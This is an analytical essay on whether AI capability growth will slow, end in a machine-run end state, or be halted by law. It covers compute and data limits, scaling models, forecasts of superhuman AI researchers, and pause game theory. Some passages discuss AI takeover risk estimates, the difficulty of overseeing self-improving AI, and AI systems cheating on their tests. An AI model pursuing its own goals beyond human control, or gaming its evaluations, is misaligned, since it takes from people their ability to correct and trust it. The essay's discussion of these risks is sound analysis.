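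Political resistance has made little difference to these totals so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite *The Economist*'s count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that local opposition stopped in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth of projects cancelled over three years. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, put the four companies' capital spending at about $410 billion in 2025 and expected it to rise by 77% in 2026. The three years of cancellations come to less than an eighth of the four companies' expected spending for 2026. Opposition could matter more in future, particularly if it spreads to the few places with spare electricity.

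The size of the economy sets a harder limit, because productivity may not grow fast enough to support the investment that AI research needs. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia and one of Cunningham's co-authors, calls this problem "running out of GDP". His essay on it was still forthcoming in September 2026, but the joint paper outlines the idea. If the four companies' spending kept rising by 77% a year, it would pass $4 trillion in 2029, about 13% of today's American GDP of roughly $30 trillion, and would exceed that entire GDP in 2033.

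AI could postpone this limit by making the economy bigger, since extra output would pay for extra chips. Cunningham and colleagues find little sign of a large effect so far. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. AI companies' own revenues have grown about threefold a year, but the companies still fund most of their spending with investors' money.

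*Slowdown After 2028* puts the limit at about 2029, unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. After that, pre-training compute would take until about 2050 to repeat this decade's growth. Storm, in a working paper for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, expects investors' enthusiasm for AI infrastructure to collapse "rather sooner than later". A crash could halt new construction for years, as falling budgets did at NASA. But the chips already in place would keep working, and somebody would probably buy them cheaply.

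### Data and ideas

Developers may also run out of human-written text. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, the most widely used rule for training language models, a developer with more compute should increase data and model size in equal proportion. If compute grows 4.5 times a year, data has to grow by the square root of that, about 2.1 times a year, or twentyfold in four years. The supply of human-written text grows much more slowly, and *Slowdown After 2028* projects that developers will run out around 2029.

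Developers can make up for some of the shortage of new text. Cunningham and colleagues regard better filtering of existing text as a one-time gain, but think developers may be able to keep producing material for the later stages of training, perhaps with AI's help. A model can practise on any number of problems if a computer can check its answers. Nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend on such data, so the supply is hard to forecast. *Slowdown After 2028* also mentions signs that this practice mostly draws out abilities a model already had from pre-training, in which case it would be a poor substitute for new text.

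In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) thinks ideas will become the scarce resource. He expects models to be superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to run large clusters of chips. He also expects experiments to become much easier, but doesn't think this will produce dramatically different kinds of models. His forecast allows for very fast progress at some tasks and a plateau at others, which a single index of capability would average together.

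### From slower compute to slower progress

Compute growth could slow around 2029 without stopping. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated what that would do to time horizons. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A · C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, which rises as better methods get more from each unit of compute. The product A · C is effective compute. E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. In the second equation, more experiments make algorithms improve faster, while a positive β makes each further percentage gain harder to find.

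If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, algorithmic efficiency eventually grows at a constant multiple, λ/β, of that rate. Time horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill and colleagues derive from these facts that the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so time horizons would grow half as fast if compute growth halved.

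To test part of the model, they compared larger and smaller versions of two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use nearly the same algorithms and differ mainly in compute. A single slope relating the logarithm of compute to the logarithm of the time horizon explained about 91% of the remaining variation across 30 data points. The trend flattened somewhat at the top, which could be an early sign of diminishing returns, but the researchers suspected it was because Meta had trained its large Llama models on no more data than its small ones. After they corrected for this, the slope explained about 95% of the variation. They don't consider evidence from two model families decisive.

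They then applied the model to OpenAI's own forecast of its spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. The slowdown delays AI reaching a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability from 2029, the date on the old trend, to 2033. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because the 80% horizon is shorter when the slowdown begins and more of its growth has to happen at the slower pace. If compute is scarce, Marcus's reliability gap will therefore take much longer to close.

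Kwa and colleagues had expected a milder effect, with developers making up part of the loss by investing more in algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues rule most of that out by assumption, since compute is the only input to algorithmic research in their main model. They acknowledge that the forecast would fail if AI researchers could speed up progress without extra compute. The model is also based on horizons that double every seven months, but by November 2026 METR found them doubling about every 3.6 months. If growth in horizons tracks growth in compute, compute growth should have nearly doubled too, but published estimates show no such jump. At the new pace, a one-month horizon would arrive in autumn 2027, before the predicted slowdown starts.

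### Slower growth is not a plateau

Even a severe slowdown of this kind would leave capability rising. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each tenfold increase in training compute goes with a gain of about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and that this relationship has held across many orders of magnitude. When compute grows 4.5 times a year, a tenfold increase takes about a year and a half. If spending then levels off and compute grows only as fast as computing gets cheaper, about 1.5 times a year by Genewein and colleagues' figure, the same 15-point gain would take about 5.7 years, which people used to the old pace might well call a plateau.

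Compute could also stop growing altogether, because of its cost or because governments forbid larger training runs. Better algorithms would then be the only source of growth. Suppose that compute had been growing 4.5 times a year and algorithmic efficiency 3 times, so that effective compute grew 13.5 times. In logarithms:

ln 4.5 + ln 3 = 1.50 + 1.10 = 2.60

When compute stops growing, its contribution of 1.50 disappears and the 1.10 from algorithms remains, which is about 42% of the earlier growth. Progress that used to take one year would take nearly two and a half. The percentage depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 1.5 times a year for small models to 10 times a year for the whole development process. At 1.5 times, 21% of the growth remains, and at 10 times, 60%.

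The 42% assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same rate after compute stops growing. In Whitfill and colleagues' model their improvement slows, at least if compute for experiments stops growing too. Suppose experimental compute had also been growing 4.5-fold a year, and that doubling it would double the speed of research (λ = 1). Algorithms would then improve about twofold in the first year after the halt but only 7.6-fold in ten years, which is less than effective compute grew in a single year before the halt. If experimental compute had a weaker effect (λ = ½), the ten-year improvement would be about 23-fold. How much algorithmic progress slows therefore depends on the reason for the halt. A shortage of money would limit experiments along with final training runs, while a law that capped only the largest runs would leave developers free to experiment.

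### Whether better algorithms need bigger computers

On a rival account, algorithms would contribute even less once compute stops growing. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the sources of past efficiency gains. An earlier study had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements one at a time from a small model and measured how much more compute it needed. Together, the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten.

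Much larger gains came from methods that work better the more compute a developer has. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, an older design it replaced. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the compute levels of 2017 gives a gap of about 77 times. The change to transformers and the switch to Chinchilla scaling account for 88% of the gains the researchers could reconstruct, measured in logarithms. If that is right, a good part of the apparently steady progress in methods came from two old ideas that became more valuable as developers used more compute.

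In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues take this to its extreme. The usual assumption is that capability equals algorithmic efficiency times training compute, A × T. They consider this instead:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Better algorithms now help only while A is smaller than T. Once A reaches T, capability stays at T² until compute grows. How long progress would continue after compute stopped growing therefore depends on how far A was behind T at that point. The table shows capability in each model as a multiple of its value on the day compute stopped growing, assuming T was then nine times A.

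| Years after the halt | A × T, algorithms still improve threefold a year | A × T, algorithms depend on experiments (λ = 1) | min(A, T) × T, algorithms still improve threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.0 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 | 2.8 | 9 |
| 5 | 243 | 4.8 | 9 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 7.6 | 9 |

Only the last column shows a plateau in the strict sense. It matches the first column for the first two years, so even if progress did halt, it would take some time to tell which model was right.

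Gundlach and colleagues' evidence does not establish the extreme version. Their largest transformer had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the largest Llama 3.1 model has about 14,000 times as many, so they had to extrapolate a long way to reach the frontier. Better algorithms may also help more at large scale while still helping somewhat at a fixed scale. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) interprets the finding as a rise in the exponent that relates capability to compute. If capability is T^a, where T is compute, and researchers keep raising a, large models gain most, but a model with a fixed amount of compute improves too. Cunningham and colleagues summarize the evidence as showing that small models became about 1.5 times more efficient each year, compared with 2.5 times at the frontier.

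Cunningham and colleagues themselves raise a deeper problem with the historical record. Compute grew throughout the period, so developers had good reason to look for methods that work well on larger computers and little reason to look for methods that get more out of a fixed amount of compute. Methods of the second kind may exist undiscovered. University laboratories, which can't afford large runs, already do some of the searching for them. Measuring the same algorithms at several scales would help to separate the explanations, and Cunningham and colleagues have asked AI companies to publish data that would allow this.

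## The case that growth ends in a settled state run by machines

AI progress could also end because AI has already made most of the improvements that physics allows. Some researchers expect AI to take over AI research within a few years and then improve much faster than it does now. If they are right, AI could eventually reach that limit, and the present period, in which people keep adjusting to better systems, would be a short transition from a world run by people to one run by machines.

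### Good's argument

The idea goes back to I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

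The argument doesn't show that repeated improvement leads to an explosion. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, the next manages 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. The improvements never stop, but no machine is ever more than about 21% better than the first. An explosion requires each machine's extra ability to outweigh the growing difficulty of the next improvement. Researchers can't settle whether it does by logic alone, so they have to measure it.

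Good also didn't account for the time it takes to build things, since even the best chip design needs a factory. Many people who now expect an explosion therefore think it would start in software, with AI finding ways to get much more out of chips that companies already own. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist by the end of the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

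### The forecasts of late 2026

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over its own development. On 10 November 2026 the group moved its forecasts earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which gives dates for two milestones. The first, a Superhuman AI Researcher, exists once a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The second, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. All the group's forecasters now think the first will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development, and they put the chance of the second arriving before 2028 at 35–65%.

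The evidence that moved them most was METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mainly because of AI. Outsiders can't check that estimate properly. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important data behind it, saying competitors could have used the data.

Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's own model gave less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up from AI by November. Lifland and colleagues say they have not reached strong conclusions about why the model was wrong. When they kept only the model runs that matched METR's estimate, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. These dates are fairly close, but several of the methods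 depend on data about Anthropic, so an error in that data would affect them all.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, has changed his forecast a good deal. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* puts his median at roughly 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by November 2020 and 2027 by December 2022. These figures don't all refer to the same event, and the first two are guesses based on his answers to other questions. Still, a forecast that moved by about 40 years in under three years did not have a very firm basis.

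Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, reached similar conclusions that month, speaking only for himself. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. By superintelligence he means AI so much better than people at almost everything that humans would have very little chance of competing with or controlling it. He thinks the risk of an AI takeover in the next year is closer to 10% than to 1%, and well above 10% if developers go ahead at full speed.

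In his Hinton Lectures, Christiano sees a "high risk" of AI takeover within three years (*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026). He thinks the chance of a takeover would be about even if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, but he gives no date for this. He adds that he has no quantitative model or set of comparable events to work from, so any number is a personal judgement.

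Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, are more cautious about dates. In their report, first published in June 2026, they think human-level AGI may arrive within the next decade, but they attach no probability to it. They would count a system as artificial superintelligence (ASI) only if it outperformed tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who worked on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and did so perhaps ten times faster. They think AI is unlikely to stop near human level, because developers can copy a digital system along with everything it has learned, run it faster on better hardware and pool the experience of many copies. But they accept that current methods could reach their limits by the end of this decade.

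Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that an explosion in software is possible but doubts it is close. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil puts the chance of one within three years at 10–20%, while Kokotajlo puts it at over 50%. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, would be surprised but not shocked if no system came close to a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2028. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel expects superintelligence by 2030.

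| Forecaster (all November 2026, except Genewein and colleagues) | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | probably in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz, in thezvi | Superhuman AI Researcher | somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Christiano, in Patel | superintelligence | about 1 in 3 within a year, without a slowdown |
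| Christiano, in Patel | AI takeover | closer to 10% than to 1% within a year |
| Kokotajlo, in Patel | software explosion | over 50% within three years |
| Erdil, in Patel | software explosion | 10–20% within three years |
| Erdil, in Patel | full automation | median 2040 |
| Patel | superintelligence | by 2030 |
| Genewein and colleagues | human-level AGI | perhaps within a decade; no probability |

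The widest disagreement is about what happens if the explosion doesn't come soon. Kokotajlo's figure for the next three years is at least two and a half times Erdil's, but Patel reports that both consider this gap fairly small because even the lower figure would justify a serious plan. Erdil's median for full automation, however, is 13 years later than the date Kokotajlo thinks most likely for automating AI research. Those are different milestones, though Kokotajlo thinks automating AI research would quickly lead to full automation. Mother Jones notes that even most people who worry about a takeover expect the extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months.

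### Why the growth would end

These forecasts are mostly about how the passage to an end state begins. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that Christiano told a Toronto audience AI cannot keep its present pace indefinitely. But he saw no evidence of a slowdown in the next four years, and thought another ten years of progress reasonably likely.

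Such growth might end in what Nick Bostrom calls technological maturity. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he defines this as having capabilities that give "a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the maximum" that could feasibly be achieved. A civilisation at that point could still write music, explore and argue, but its batteries, drugs and computers would already be nearly as good as they can be.

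People who expect AI progress to explode soon have a particular reason to take this end point seriously. If the stock of possible improvements is finite, faster research uses it up sooner. An economy can grow 2% a year for a very long time before it reaches the limits of physics, but a technology that improves tenfold every year reaches them within decades.

If AI keeps speeding up science and technology, Genewein and colleagues expect a series of large changes to society rather than a single jump to an end state. People living through these changes might find them hard to distinguish from Nate Jones's permanent frontier for quite some time.

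### How far away the physical limits are

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that a computer must release a minimum amount of heat whenever it erases a bit, the smallest unit of information. The minimum depends only on temperature. At 300 kelvin, which is a warm room, it is:

E = k · T · ln 2 = (1.38 × 10⁻²³) × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the temperature.

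Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second on 700 watts, or roughly 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. That is about 240 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit, but each operation erases many bits. If it erases a thousand, a round figure for illustration, the chip still uses about 240,000 times the minimum energy. If energy efficiency improved 1.5-fold a year, the rate at which computing power per dollar has grown, chips would close that gap in about 31 years.

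Ordinary chip designs would probably stall well before then. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), estimated that CMOS, the standard technology, could become only about two hundred times more efficient than 2023 processors. If efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year, chips would reach that limit in about 13 years. Better technologies might replace CMOS. Landauer's minimum applies only to erasing information, so reversible computers, which can run their steps backwards and avoid most erasures, could in principle use less energy, but nobody has built one that competes with ordinary chips.

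The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated a more fundamental limit in *Ultimate Physical Limits to Computation* (2000). Quantum mechanics restricts how quickly a system with a given energy can change from one distinguishable state to another. A one-kilogram computer that could use all the energy in its mass would be limited to about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, more than 10³⁰ times faster than today's chips. In a volume of one litre, it could store about 10³¹ bits. But such a machine would be a ball of plasma at hundreds of millions of degrees, so engineers are unlikely to get close to Lloyd's limit.

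Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has tried to estimate a limit that matters more in practice. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) suggests that better software, better chips and the production of many more chips could increase effective compute by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, before it reaches physical limits. The top of that range is ten billion times the bottom, and the software estimate is especially uncertain because nobody knows how little computation intelligence requires.

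A headroom of N factors of ten and a growth rate of g factors of ten a year give a simple upper limit:

longest possible duration of growth at that rate = N / g years

Genewein and colleagues estimate g by multiplying three trends. Computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold and algorithms become 3 times as efficient. Together these give 11.25-fold growth, which they round down to 10, so g is 1. If spending stopped growing, the other two trends would give 4.5-fold growth, or a g of 0.65.

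| Growth in effective compute | g | Years if N = 20 | Years if N = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold a year (spending stays flat) | 0.65 | 31 | 46 |
| 10-fold a year (recent trend) | 1 | 20 | 30 |
| 100-fold a year (twice the trend) | 2 | 10 | 15 |
| 10 billion-fold a year (ten years' progress in one) | 10 | 2 | 3 |

The last row matches a possibility that Christiano raises in the interview, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026). Software might conceivably improve that fast for a while, but factories and power stations could not, so AI could hardly use up all the headroom in two or three years.

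If growth accelerates, the amount of headroom has little effect on when growth reaches its limit. Suppose the growth rate g starts at one factor of ten per year and doubles every year. AI would then use up 20 factors of ten in about 3.9 years and 30 factors in about 4.4, so ten billion times more headroom would delay the limit by roughly six months.

The formula sets only a maximum. If Forethought's range is right, exponential growth on the recent trend could not continue past roughly the 2050s, but it could stop in 2029, with nearly all the headroom unused, if money or data ran out. Some growth could also continue after the headroom was used up. The volume reached by a civilisation spreading through space at constant speed would grow with the cube of time, so the volume's growth rate would fall to about 3% a year after a century and 0.3% after a thousand years.

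### What happens to the people who operate AI

On this view, skill in working with AI is valuable during the passage to the end state, then loses most of its economic value. The definition of a Superhuman AI Researcher implies this for AI research, since the company would then prefer the machines alone to the best people alone. A person might still add something to a team of machines, but Good's argument gives no reason to think that would last.

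Kokotajlo and Erdil both think machines will eventually do this work, so how much the skill is worth depends heavily on when. Someone who starts practising Jones's frontier operations in December 2026 might have a year or two to use the skill if Kokotajlo is right. If Erdil's median of 2040 is right, she would have more than a decade, which is long enough to build a career on.

People's work during the passage could also affect which end state follows. Good's condition was that the machine should be docile, and somebody has to check that it is. Checking may become difficult quite early. BetaKit reports Christiano's prediction that people will soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow, and will need AI to measure and review other AI. A researcher who can still catch a system cheating on its tests would then be doing work of great historical importance, even if she were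 no longer needed a few years later.

A world run by machines could be good or bad for people. Christiano defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals making the decisions, with people no longer able to stop them. He thinks many people might well die, and that even if they survived, humanity would have lost its self-determination. In a better version, machines do nearly all the work but people still decide what it is for. Genewein and colleagues seem closer to this picture, pointing out that even if people could add nothing to ASI's thinking, they would still be needed to direct it towards results they find worthwhile.

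It isn't clear that people would keep that role. In early December, thezvi reported in *AI #197* that many people in the debate oppose handing the future to AI, but that many also see strong pressures to do so once superintelligence exists. For example, a government whose rivals let AI run their armies and economies might feel it had to do the same.

### Objections to a settled end

AI could keep becoming more useful after computing power reaches a limit. A fixed amount of computing power can keep producing medicines, films and scientific results, and people value these for reasons that have little to do with the number of operations behind them. It is also uncertain how capability depends on computing, and Genewein and colleagues consider two extremes. If capability rises in proportion to effective compute, 20 more factors of ten would multiply it by 10^20. If each further step in capability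 needs ten times as much effective compute as the last, the same increase would bring only 20 more steps. Even if we knew N precisely, we would therefore know rather little about what AI could do at the end.

Defenders of the end state can reply that usefulness can't keep growing at a constant percentage either. Holden Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On* (2021) calculates that 2% annual growth would make the economy about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times larger in 8,200 years. Each atom in the galaxy would then have to support several economies the size of today's. This reply holds over thousands of years, but not over the few decades that anyone now plans for. In that time, the value people get from AI could keep rising well after the hardware had stopped improving.

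Knowledge may stay open-ended too. David Deutsch's argument that progress need not end applies to explanations as well as machines, and mathematicians will not run out of theorems to prove. Bostrom's definition is compatible with this because it covers productivity and control over nature, not all knowledge. A mature civilisation could go on proving theorems for millions of years without getting noticeably better at making things, much as Mill hoped culture would keep developing after wealth had stopped growing. But Deutsch might reasonably ask how anyone could know that a civilisation was close to the maximum. People in 1900 could not have listed nuclear power among the capabilities they lacked. Landauer's and Lloyd's limits follow from known physics, and a new theory could reveal capabilities no one has thought of.

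The end state might also be unstable. Mature technology doesn't by itself stop groups of machines from competing for energy, changing their goals or going to war, and if they kept overthrowing one another, life would not be settled for the people among them. Genewein and colleagues describe several possible societies of advanced AI, including one in which vast collectives of nearly identical systems cooperate closely and another in which very different systems compete and reorganise through something like a market. The market-like society could keep changing long after technology had matured.

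Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make the strongest case for stability in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022). People die, and their successors interpret their wishes differently, but a digital system can store exact copies of its goals and use them to correct later errors. They argue that an institution run by such systems could probably pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, perhaps trillions, if nothing outside it interfered. If they are right, a lasting end state is possible but not necessarily likely, since a single institution, or several that kept their agreements, would first have to become powerful enough that no rival could overturn it.

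## The case for settling the frontier by law or agreement

AI capability could also stop rising because people decide that it should. Governments could forbid companies to build stronger systems, or the few companies at the frontier could agree to stop. In 2026, American and British lawmakers drafted bills to impose such a ban, and some of the people who build the systems supported the bills.

The proposals differ in what they would stop. A company can train a new model, use AI to automate its research, release a model to the public, or use it only internally. A rule against one of these activities may still allow the others.

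### What the proposals would freeze

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The Act would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could be forcibly dissolved, a penalty the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty" (MeriTalk, *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*). *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a British bill with the same aim.

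Sanders and Casar changed their bill's definition of superintelligence within three weeks. An early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that match human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", a definition that some current models arguably already met. The later version, in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers AI that exceeds human performance across most domains or is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity.

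The Act would affect current models anyway, through a second list. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, even for internal use. The first trait is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors say today's models can already automate such research, so Reason concludes the Act would outlaw systems the leading companies now use. Reason considers this a flaw. Someone who wants an immediate pause might not, but outlawing current systems will make the bill harder to pass.

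Casar now also favours a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, and hopes it could win some Republican votes. The bill would need to define the term, which the Act uses once without defining. Claude already writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase, so Congress would have to decide how much automation is too much.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He expects that progress "will still seem fast". Under his plan, as summarised in Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, outside evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits, and governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian states.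 His second essay proposes principles for legislation. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, one is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Under such a limit the growth rate might settle, but capability would keep rising.

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft made a similar proposal in a paper covered by the Greek site InfoCom (*Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»*, 2026). They suggest limiting how fast capability may grow and monitoring high-stakes experiments, with the power to stop them.

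The AI Futures Project, quoted by thezvi, would ideally like an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. They expect Anthropic would do so if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and could prove it. They argue that a pause by one company would mostly change which company was in front.

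| Proposal | What would stop | What could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | superintelligence, permanently; advanced development, until rules exist; any use of systems with a listed trait | use of weaker systems |
| Casar's narrower ban | AI that builds its own successors | research led by people, release and ordinary use |
| Amodei's pacing | nothing outright, but gains would be slower | training, research and release |
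| Verified pause | frontier development, for a time | use of existing models |
| Withholding models | public release | training, automated research and internal use |

### Why withholding models is not enough

The last row describes an option that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating in November 2026. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that employees disagreed over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use and whether to train new ones at all. Another option, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, is to offer the strongest systems only through restricted applications for businesses, science and mathematics. Elon Musk also says, in Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, that research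 is unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

A company can still use a model it withholds to build the next one. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had no plans to release a system it called Model 2. Anthropic's staff still used Model 2 and another model "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. InfoCom reports Anthropic's estimate that its systems completed 26% of its AI research and development that month with only high-level supervision, up from 1% in March. Daily Sabah reports that an Anthropic mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of an unreleased Claude model.

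A long freeze on releases would probably slow research somewhat, because developers would lose revenue that helps pay for training. It would also hide progress from everyone else, so a programmer might get several years of improvements at once when the freeze ended. An Anthropic spokesperson raised a more immediate objection, telling Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

### Whether a halt would be stable

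In game theory, an outcome is an equilibrium if no party can do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to pause. The numbers below are invented. Each pair gives A's result first, then B's, and higher numbers are better.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

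If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing too and 4 by continuing and taking the lead. If B continues, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by continuing. A therefore does better by continuing, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both continue and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which a mutual pause is not an equilibrium.

Companies have sometimes behaved in this way. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that when Anthropic refused the US Defense Department on safety grounds, OpenAI announced its own deal for classified networks within hours. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes OpenAI slowing the release of its Astra model over cybersecurity risks, while Anthropic said that with the right safeguards it did not need to pause. OpenAI has since released Astra, so the delay was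 short, but developers evidently care about some things besides the lead.

Verification and penalties can make a mutual pause stable. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability p, early enough for the other developer to resume work and bring both back to 1. The cheat also pays a penalty F. If T is the payoff from cheating undetected, a developer that expects its rival to pause does at least as well by pausing when:

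(1 − p) · T + p · (1 − F) ≤ 3, which means p ≥ (T − 3) / (T − 1 + F)

In the table, T is 4, and inspectors have to catch at least about 33% of cheats with no penalty, or 10% with a penalty of 7. But Hinton and his co-authors warn that if AI automates its own research, a small lead could become a decisive advantage for a company or a state. If that raises T to 10, inspectors would have to catch 78% of cheats without the penalty and 44% with it. A ban on recursive self-improvement would therefore be most tempting to break in the circumstances its supporters fear.

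Catching cheats would be difficult. Favaro and Clark point out that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo and its inputs have many other uses. They cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 as proof that rivals can verify an agreement about complex technology, but such systems took decades to build. Inspection is also risky for whoever submits to it. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that inspectors have to see enough to confirm that a state is complying without seeing so much that they endanger its security. Similarly, an inspector who understands an AI company's training runs may also learn its most valuable methods.

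Outside evaluators already do some of this work. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic has said it is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access. But the access remains at the company's discretion, and while the project was under way Anthropic offered a job to a co-author of METR's report on its research, who declined. Government inspectors could have firmer rights of access at American companies, but they could enter a Chinese data centre only if China agreed. Prison terms and the dissolution of companies would not work as penalties against a foreign state.

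Fear of the outcome changes the payoffs themselves. Suppose both developers expect a loss of x if either one continues, because a dangerous system would harm them both. With x = 2, the table becomes:

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| A continues | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

Now neither developer gains by breaking a mutual pause, even without inspectors. But it is also an equilibrium for both to continue, since a developer that stops alone still faces the danger and loses the race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and the result depends on trust. A expects to do better by pausing only if it thinks the probability that B will pause is above 1/x, which is one half when x is 2 and one fifth when x is 5. Inspectors can help just by showing each developer that the other has stopped.

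The case for pausing is stronger if a race between two developers is more dangerous than one developer working alone. Suppose each developer loses 2 when one continues and 4 when both do, and gains 1 if it continues itself. If its rival continues, a developer gets −2 by pausing and −3 by continuing. If its rival pauses, it gets 0 by pausing and −1 by continuing, so it should pause in either case.

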